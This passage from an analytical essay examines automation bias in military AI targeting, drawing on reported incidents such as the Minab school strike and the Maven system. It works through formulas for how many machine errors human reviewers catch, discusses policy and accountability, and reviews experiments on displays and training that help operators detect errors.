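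Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the manifest contradicted the chatbot's answer. It is a poor description of the officers who prepared to board the ship, because they seem to have thought they were relying on a person. Training them to be wary of AI would have done little good unless somebody had told them that AI had helped write the report.

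The checking inequality from earlier clearly favors comparing the report with the manifest, even if the report was very likely to be right. The comparison would have taken little time, and the possible harm was a clash between two nuclear powers. The officials did check, but so late that a few more minutes' delay might have made the check useless.

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The unknown cargo matters more, because the chatbot may have invented a nuclear component, or it may have misread a real item that has both civilian and nuclear uses, which a human analyst could also have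 done.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and the military had not confirmed it when CNN published. Other outlets repeat CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it, and some details differ between versions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify where the ship was bound. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, says the supposed components were heading for Iran.

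One source told CNN that this wasn't the only such error, but nobody has published a count. Officials also said the US government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

### Lavender

People were arguing about AI-generated target lists well before the Iran war. Keating recounts reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected Hamas members. Its identifications were reportedly wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The magazine's sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. At a 10 percent error rate, up to 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, although the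 military didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because analysts may not have carried out the required checks. Records of individual decisions could show whether they did, but the military hasn't released them.

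### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, brings together military intelligence and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Manson reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that the system draws on more than 150 data sources and contains several language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly, from more than 20,000 military users in May 2025 (The Decoder, *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*) to over 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). As with a fused cockpit display, staff have less to piece together but also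 fewer separate screens that might disagree.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 within a month. An article in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision, which is the first day divided by 1,000, but staff had prepared many targets beforehand and could work on several at once.

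It is unclear how many of the targets came from Maven. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system had suggested hundreds, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A later Decoder article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, says it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The military struck the same number of targets, so that figure may be a count of strikes rather than AI suggestions.

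A spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described a more modest role for AI. He told Manson that it initially screened incoming data, which left analysts free for higher-level analysis and verification. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

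Even if people make every final decision, someone has to choose the software's purpose. That purpose shapes what a commander sees before he decides, as the exchange rate does in a route planner. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The software does not assess whether more strikes would win the war.

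### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. By September, the US had acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base but had not publicly accepted responsibility.

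The school stood on land that had once been part of the base. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. People reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, which still listed the site as military.

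Every detailed account gives that outdated record as the likely cause, including those that disagree about AI's role. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so the evidence comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, Centcom declined to comment on whether AI had played a part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Nobody has shown that AI first nominated the school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the US had built up over decades, in which case no AI had to propose it. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, gives Maven a larger role, reporting that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

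Both accounts can be right if people put the site on the list and Maven helped move it to the top. It would still be unclear whether a language model or an ordinary sorting rule produced the recommendation, and whether planners would have chosen the site for the first day anyway. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack.

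The accounts also differ on why nobody caught the outdated record. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven. According to Torpey, some users expected it to flag old records and contradictions, though it isn't clear why they thought it would. If so, missing the outdated record was an omission error.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings marking some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If the school's record had such a warning, the commanders overrode a correct machine warning rather than deferring to the machine.

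Different people could have made each mistake. Junior staff may have assumed nothing was wrong because Maven gave no warning, while commanders may have dismissed the warnings. Better warnings would help people who were waiting for one, but not commanders who had already decided to go ahead without a check.

Either way, there was evidence against the label outside the targeting system, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional further check of the intelligence behind each target, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this check for the opening day of a war. It is unclear whether Centcom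 carried it out for the school.

Officials also say in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) that the demand for an overwhelming first attack left staff less time to finalise targets. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch. The investigators' criticism of Maven's users, even if fair, therefore covers only one of several failures, and a planner without AI could have taken the same outdated record from the same database.

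### Changes to Maven after the strike

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, but it still changed the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes by Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

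Public information, such as a map listing or a school's website, is probably the most useful addition because it comes from people who had no part in the military's original mistake. If Maven only re-read the official database, it could find the same wrong label and treat it as confirmation. Albergotti's sources similarly argued in AI's favour that an ordinary internet search could have prevented the strike. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so an error it flags for one planner may remain there for the next.

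The changes also give staff a better reason to expect a warning when something is wrong, and so to stop looking when there isn't one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed targets are based on outdated records, and reviewers without the new functions would find 10 of them.

| | Found by software | Found by reviewers | Outdated targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new functions | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Good software, reviewers keep checking | 12 | 4 | 4 |
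| Good software, reviewers stop checking | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Weaker software, reviewers stop checking | 8 | 0 | 12 |

Weaker software would leave the military with more bad targets than before, even though it found real errors. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the software would catch some errors in every row of the table except the first.

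## How many errors a human approval step catches

Anyone who approves a machine's recommendations is acting as an error detector, so the useful measure of an approval step is how many errors get past it:

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − d)

If a reviewer receives N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewer detects a share d of the wrong ones, then N × e × (1 − d) errors pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a targeting staff receives 1,000 recommendations, 5 percent are wrong, and the reviewer detects 60 percent of the errors. Of the 50 errors, 20 pass. If new software produces twice as many recommendations at the same error rate, and the hurried reviewer detects only 30 percent of the errors, 70 pass.

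Lack of time could plausibly cut detection that much. Suppose a reviewer has 25 hours to check a batch, which allows 90 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations or 45 seconds for each of 2,000. If every second of checking has the same chance of exposing an error, a reviewer who misses 40 percent of errors in 90 seconds will miss √0.4, or about 63 percent, in 45. If the reviewer spends the first 16 seconds of each review reading the recommendation, the share missed in 45 seconds rises to about 70 percent.

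At the higher volume, the machine's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 1.4 percent to bring the number of errors back to 20. Faster targeting may also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

### Rejecting good recommendations

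A reviewer also rejects some recommendations that are right. If f is the share of good ones he rejects, then:

good recommendations rejected = N × (1 − e) × f

With f at 4 percent, again an invented figure, the two cases look like this:

| | 1,000 recommendations | 2,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer stops | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 70 |
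| Good recommendations rejected | 38 | 76 |

The reviewer stops 30 errors in both cases, so a commander who judged the approval step by that count would see no change, even though the number of errors getting through had more than tripled.

If L is the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation and R is the harm from rejecting a good one, the approval step does more good than harm when:

e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × R

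L has to be about 1.3 times R at the lower volume and about 2.5 times R at the higher volume. A planned strike on a building will usually meet both conditions, because a wrong strike can kill a family while a wrong refusal may only postpone an attack. It's less clear whether a ship under missile attack would meet them, because refusing a good recommendation could mean losing the ship.

Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. Under the manual, they are to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Kahn argues that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. Her example is a good reason not to assume that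 human control always helps, but identifying targets varies more from case to case than a catapult launch, which is nearly the same every time.

### Measured detection rates

No military seems to have published a value of d for a real targeting staff. In September 2026, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that the Pentagon's haste to adopt AI may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). For now, the best figures come from the experiments in earlier sections, once their results are converted into the share of machine errors that people caught.

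| Who was checking, and what went wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots, false engine-fire message | 0% |
| People watching a routine of steady reliability, missed malfunctions | About a third |
| Students, wrong instruction from a monitor | 35% |
| Convoy leaders, wrong route change with no reason given | 46% |
| Students, monitor silent when it should have prompted | 60% |
| People watching a routine of changing reliability, missed malfunctions | About four fifths |
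| Convoy leaders, wrong route change with a reason given | 81% |

The range is too wide for an air force to use any one figure from it as an estimate. Most of the participants were untrained, and professionals might do better, although the pilots at the top of the table were professionals. The task was also easier in one respect than checking a real target list, because the researchers planted errors that participants could find from the evidence in front of them. Many errors in a real list can't be found that way.

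### Why a summary hides errors

A reviewer can detect an error only if it leaves some trace in what he sees. So d is really two quantities multiplied together:

d = v × q

The share of errors a reviewer detects is v × q, where v is the share that leave a visible trace in the material he sees and q is the chance that he notices a trace. Suppose he sees only the machine's own summary, 20 percent of errors leave a trace in it, and he notices 90 percent of the traces. He then detects 18 percent of the errors, and even if he noticed every trace, he would detect only 20 percent. If he also has the original documents, v might rise to 80 percent. Even if the extra reading lowered q to 70 percent, he would then detect 56 percent of the errors.

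Mistakes are hard to spot in a summary because the summary repeats them. If a chatbot misreads a cargo list, as may have happened in the case of the Chinese ship, its summary describes the wrong cargo, and the reader can't detect the misreading without the list. A summary can also match an outdated database record and still be wrong about a building that changed use years ago. The machine also selects which facts to include, so the summary may omit details that don't fit its conclusion.

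Asking the machine for its reasons helps only if the reviewer can check them against another source. In the convoy experiment, participants could use a reason such as "dense fog" to decide what to look for on the map and in the command post's messages.

Giving the reviewer an independent source raises v, and giving him more time raises q. He also needs the authority to refuse, because noticing an error doesn't by itself stop the strike. If approving takes one click but refusing means a difficult conversation with a colonel, he may refuse only half of the bad recommendations he notices, which would halve d.

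The reviewer also needs feedback afterwards. If a missile destroys the wrong building, the images still show a destroyed building, so he may count the strike as a success unless somebody investigates. He learns even less from the targets he rejects, because they aren't struck and there is no result to check. After a year, he may have approved thousands of targets without knowing how often the machine was wrong or how many errors he missed.

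### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Much of what is publicly known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

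| Condition | What Petrov had |
|---|---|
| Independent source | Very little at first. Ground radars were independent, but couldn't see a missile until it rose above their horizon, several minutes later |
| Time | A few minutes |
| Authority to refuse | He could report a false alarm, although the decision to retaliate belonged to people above him |
| Feedback | No missiles arrived, but he learned that only after he had reported |

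Petrov had at most one and a half of the four conditions. He made up for the rest with knowledge that didn't come from the screen. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it.

Bayes' rule shows why the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose a real first strike would appear as five or fewer missiles only once in 100 times, while a false alarm would do so 90 times in 100. Seeing only five then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 90. The computer's warning included none of this information, so Petrov had to rely on his own idea of what an attack would look like.

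Relying on prior expectations to judge a warning can be dangerous. Petrov's expectations led him to doubt a false warning, but the Vincennes crew's expectation of an attack helped them believe one. Petrov's willingness to rely on his own judgement doesn't fully explain why he was right.

We can also learn little about d from Petrov's decision. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done the same that night, and would have dismissed a real attack too. Petrov said afterwards that he hadn't been certain. He caught an error under bad conditions, but that is a poor reason to design a system that depends on someone doing it again.

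### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

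The directive doesn't define "appropriate" as a number of seconds or a detection rate. That is partly sensible, since a planned strike allows hours for a decision and a missile attack doesn't. It does require realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements support the operator's authority to refuse. But the directive doesn't require an independent source of information for each decision, or feedback to operators on whether their past decisions were right.

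An approval step can also reduce the review a weapon receives. The directive generally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the operator would catch. The directive governs weapons, so it may not cover planning software such as Maven.

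Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the Iran war. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision by early December.

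In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation intended to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. An enemy who feeds the machine false data raises e in the formula, and will presumably choose errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice, which also lowers d. Peacetime tests would then overestimate the detection rate.

An April 2026 revision of the US military's targeting doctrine envisages future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. At present, a person initiates the action. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any guidelines.

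Changing from approval to monitoring changes what happens when nobody looks. A recommendation that needs approval waits until a person deals with it, while an action that needs only monitoring goes ahead. If the person gets round to a share m of the actions in time to stop them, the formula becomes:

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − m × d)

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 actions, 5 percent of them wrong, and a human reviewer detects 60 percent of the errors in the actions they check. A reviewer who checks every action lets 20 of the 50 errors through, but if they get to only half and the rest go ahead unchecked, 35 get through. The additional errors may be acceptable when intercepting missiles, where waiting is worse, but they are much harder to defend when bombing buildings.

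### International rules on automation bias

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding, by October 2024. Under Provision G, which Kahn and colleagues quote in full, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgements that suit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

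Training of this kind could raise q, the chance that a reviewer notices a visible error, but it can't raise v, because even a perfectly trained officer who sees only a summary can't detect an error that leaves no trace in it. Knowing what he is missing might make him ask for the documents, but he would then need time to read them.

Negotiators have also discussed automation bias under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A provisional text from May 2025 would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is vaguer than Provision G but potentially more demanding, because a state that took "detect" seriously would have to measure how often its reviewers accept wrong output.

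| What detection needs | Directive 3000.09 | Provision G | Provisional UN text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | No requirement | No requirement | Possible, as a way to "correct" bias |
| Time | "Appropriate" human judgement, with no minimum | No requirement | No requirement |
| Authority to refuse | Procedures for switching functions off | No requirement | No requirement |
| Feedback | Testing, and displays of the system's status | No requirement | Implied by "detect" |

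Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

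The UN's disarmament chief called the result of the talks a "significant achievement", and the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It may make little difference to an officer approving targets, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A target list that an officer approves line by line falls outside that description, even if he reads none of it.

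### Who is responsible for an approved error

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". On this view, a trained commander who approves a recommendation has made the decision and is responsible for it. Kahn similarly argues that autonomy doesn't absolve anyone of responsibility. Militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when ships run aground or aircraft crash, and she expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems.

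Someone who must answer for a strike has a reason to check it, and a rule that let commanders blame the software would remove that reason. But accepting responsibility doesn't make a person better at detecting errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but the platoon engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

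Ramos immediately told his commander that he himself had made the decision and was responsible for it. No machine had recommended the target, and several human sources agreed. Those sources may have been less independent than they seemed, because an intercept indicating that the enemy was near would be just as true if the movement ahead came from friendly troops. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. His case supports the first point better than the second, because human judgement failed.

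*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony that human approval can be nominal when reviewers lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The testimony came from a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses were experts from human-rights organisations, research institutes and a university, and none were from the Pentagon. Their testimony covers three of the four conditions for detection, but not feedback.

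The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the operator's expense. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

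The Gettysburg shootdown partly fits Elish's argument, because investigators blamed the captain most even though the ship's identification equipment was faulty. But they thought he had enough information to decide correctly. An operator can be careless with a faulty machine, so her argument doesn't prove that every operator who gets the blame is innocent. The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns spread responsibility more widely, so the person at the console doesn't always take all of it.

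The error formula suggests a fairer way to divide responsibility, based on who controlled each quantity. The commander who demands 1,000 targets a day sets N. Engineers and the people who maintain the databases largely determine e, though a commander can raise it by accepting less certain identifications. Kahn and colleagues argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected such a choice about confidence levels. Designers and managers determine much of d by deciding what the reviewer sees and how long he has. The reviewer is responsible for what he did with the information and time they gave him. If they gave him a summary and 20 seconds, most of the responsibility lies with other people.

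### Records for an inquiry

To divide responsibility like this, investigators have to reconstruct what the operator could have known at the time, because the final decision and the approver's name aren't enough.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the machine recommend? | The exact output, with any confidence figure, ranking or warning |
| What was the basis for it? | The raw data, the database entries as they stood then, and the software's version and settings |
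| What did the operator see? | A recording of the screen, and a list of what he could have opened |
| What did he check? | A log of which items he opened, and for how long |
| What had other people told him? | Voice and text messages, timed by the same clock as the screen |
| Why did he approve or refuse? | A short reason, recorded before anyone knew the outcome |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Staff may correct a database after an accident and overwrite the entry that caused it. A language model can produce a different answer to the same question a minute later, so running it again won't reliably reproduce the first answer. The system has to save the original answer, the question and every document the model used.

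War on the Rocks cites the US military's review of a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and what they assumed. If a strike followed an AI recommendation, investigators could still establish what the analysts saw, but they might be unable to trace how the software reached that recommendation. They could at least rerun the saved version of the software on slightly different data to see whether the recommendation changed.

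A busy operator can't be expected to keep these records by hand. Petrov was reprimanded for not filling in his log during the alert, and later explained that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Automatic recording avoids this problem, but it can't capture what the operator took in. The operator's stated reason provides a little evidence of that.

Militaries would also need to keep records of ordinary decisions, including refusals, because records of disasters alone leave out the errors that reviewers stopped and so can't yield a detection rate. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer approves 932, of which 20 are wrong. Auditors who thoroughly rechecked a random quarter of the approvals would expect to find about 5 errors, and could estimate that 20 had passed. Rechecking the 68 refusals would show that 30 were correct, which gives a detection rate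 of 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. At the higher volume, the same audit would find 17 or 18 errors among the approvals, and the commander would know that the detection rate had fallen by half.

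## Which displays, training and procedures help

An audit can show a commander that his reviewers miss more errors than they used to, but not how to fix the problem. He could change what they see, how they train or the procedure they follow, or he could let the machine act without human approval. Researchers have tried versions of all four, mostly with people who are not fighter pilots or air-defence operators.

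| Remedy | Who took part | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence figure that changes with conditions | 30 instructor pilots | Moving flight simulator |
| Showing the machine's reasoning | People playing unmanned-vehicle operators | Computer simulation |
| Practising with an aid that fails | 23 engineering students | Simulated spacecraft life support |
| Warnings, prompts and a second crew member | 144 students | Flight tasks on a PC |
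| Judging before seeing the advice | 199 volunteers | Choosing food online |
| Holding people accountable | 25 airline pilots, and students | Simulated flight tasks |
| Letting the machine act | 15 test pilots | F-16s in flight |

Only the last remedy involved military pilots flying at real speeds, and the research on their trust in it had no comparison group. Scielzo and Lin's F-16 study used military pilots in a simulator, but they all had the same display, so it couldn't show whether a different one would help. The West Point survey compared cadets with civilians and did not compare types of training. The case for using most of these remedies in combat depends on military crews responding roughly as the people in these experiments did.

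### A confidence figure that changes

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80 percent of the time has to treat all its advice alike. Suppose the aid is right 95 percent of the time in two thirds of cases and 50 percent of the time in the rest, while the pilot's own judgement is right 70 percent of the time in both groups. Knowing only the aid's 80 percent average, he does best by always following it, and is right 80 times in 100. If the display identifies the cases where the aid is right only half the time, he can use his own judgement there and be right about 87 times in 100.

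McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that showed pilots a continually updated estimate of a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Correct diagnosis matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the two stalls require roughly opposite responses. One group saw the confidence display, while the other knew only the aid's overall reliability.

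Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The last result may be the most useful, since a pilot who takes bad advice can still recover if he soon doubts it. But this helps only if he can undo the action. A pilot can lower the nose after raising it, but a Patriot crew has very little time to take back a launch.

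Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, likewise argue that people need to start with the right amount of trust in an aid and adjust it as the aid's performance changes. A changing confidence figure gives them a reason to adjust if it tracks the aid's real accuracy. But if a network counts one ambiguous report three times and displays 99 percent as a result, a pilot who has learned to rely on the figure is worse off than one who ignores it.

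Engineers can test whether a display's confidence figures are accurate by collecting all the labels the computer gave with 90 percent confidence and counting how many were right. If only 70 percent were right, the display will mislead the pilots who use it most carefully. The test requires cases where somebody later confirmed the correct label, which are easy to get on a test range but scarce in a war.

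### Showing the machine's reasoning

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes an experiment in which people directed several unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. A software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. It showed its reasoning at three levels of detail, with eight missions at each level. In three of the eight missions at each level, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

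As the agent showed more information, people performed better, trusted it more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times didn't rise, whereas earlier research had usually found that showing more increased workload or slowed people down.

Explanations probably helped partly because the agent's recommendation didn't reflect facts that participants had to take into account, so they could compare the explanation with those facts. The reasons given in the convoy study helped in the same way. But in a later version of the convoy task, where people had more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency. An explanation may be most useful to someone who has enough information to test it but not enough to manage without it.

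The benefit of showing uncertainty is harder to judge. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which more detail about an agent's reasoning raised people's trust up to a point, but adding the agent's uncertainty raised it no further. A display of uncertainty should lower trust in some cases, so this result doesn't mean the display failed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that people performed better with an interface that showed uncertainty, although they seemed to find it less usable.

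Explanations can also do harm. In a 2025 review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

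Explanations can lead people to accept wrong recommendations when they treat the presence of an explanation as evidence. Suppose a display marks an aircraft as hostile and adds "no IFF reply". A crew that knows its IFF equipment has been failing can discount the label. If the display instead adds "94 percent similar to known threats", the crew has nothing to check, but the label appears better supported. Before fielding an explanation, designers should test it with some wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them with and without the explanation. They should also count how many correct recommendations people reject.

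### Opening the individual sensors

Giving operators access to the raw data seems the most direct remedy, and the F-35 has a version of it, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants could call up any reading, yet 74 percent followed a wrong diagnosis that the aid gave at the end of the session. Those who caught the error had opened an average of 89 percent of the readings needed to check earlier diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

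That gap is large, but careful people may both open more readings and think harder about them. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Everyone in the experiment had access to the readings, so the results can't show how much that access helped.

Calling up readings also takes time, which is tolerable in a slow process but not in a cockpit where the pilot has four seconds. Each reading stayed on the screen for ten seconds after a click, and then the person had to call it up again.

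A designer could instead show the underlying data only when the sensors disagree. In the earlier example of two sensors that placed one aircraft 400 metres apart, the computer plotted the midpoint because d was 2.8, below the gate of 3. It could plot both positions whenever d was above 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one correctly matched pair in 20 would exceed that threshold by chance, so the pilot would sometimes see two positions unnecessarily. This rule would direct pilots' attention to where the fused picture is least reliable, but nobody seems to have tested it on them.

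### Practising with failures

Warning people that an aid can fail helps much less than letting them see it fail. In Bahner's experiment, half of the participants trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, while the others received only a warning that it might fail. Everyone then ran a simulated plant for 100 minutes. The aid correctly handled the first nine faults but did not report the tenth.

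| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only heard about them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
| Readings opened per minute | 19 | 14 |

The second row explains the first, because one real failure taught the untrained group about as much as the whole training had taught the others. The benefit of the training is therefore that people experience their first failure where it does no damage. This matters a great deal for an air-defence crew if the first track the system fails to report would otherwise be a missile.

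People who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute in periods when the aid reported nothing wrong (last row). The drawback is that a crew would have to do this extra checking throughout a quiet watch.

The training did not improve how people checked diagnoses, but an earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. People who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. A course for pilots using a fused display would therefore have to include examples of missed aircraft, duplicate tracks and wrong identities.

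How long the effect lasts is unknown. Bahner's participants trained and took the test in one session. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that failures affected people more strongly than periods of reliable service did, which is encouraging. But a pilot may see thousands of correct tracks between failures, so a squadron would probably have to repeat the training.

Training could also stage failures too often. An aid that misses two faults in ten is far less reliable than any an air force would want to field, and a pilot trained on it might start rejecting good output from a system that fails one time in a thousand. Instructors could reduce that risk if, as well as staging failures, they told pilots the real failure rate and taught them which conditions make failure likely.

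Experience with a good system can also lead people to misplace their trust in another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car carried their trust over to other, possibly weaker, systems. A pilot who moves between aircraft or software versions could do the same. The paper recommends standards for what users must understand before they qualify on a system, which a military can enforce much more easily than a car company can.

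### Warnings, prompts and a second crew member

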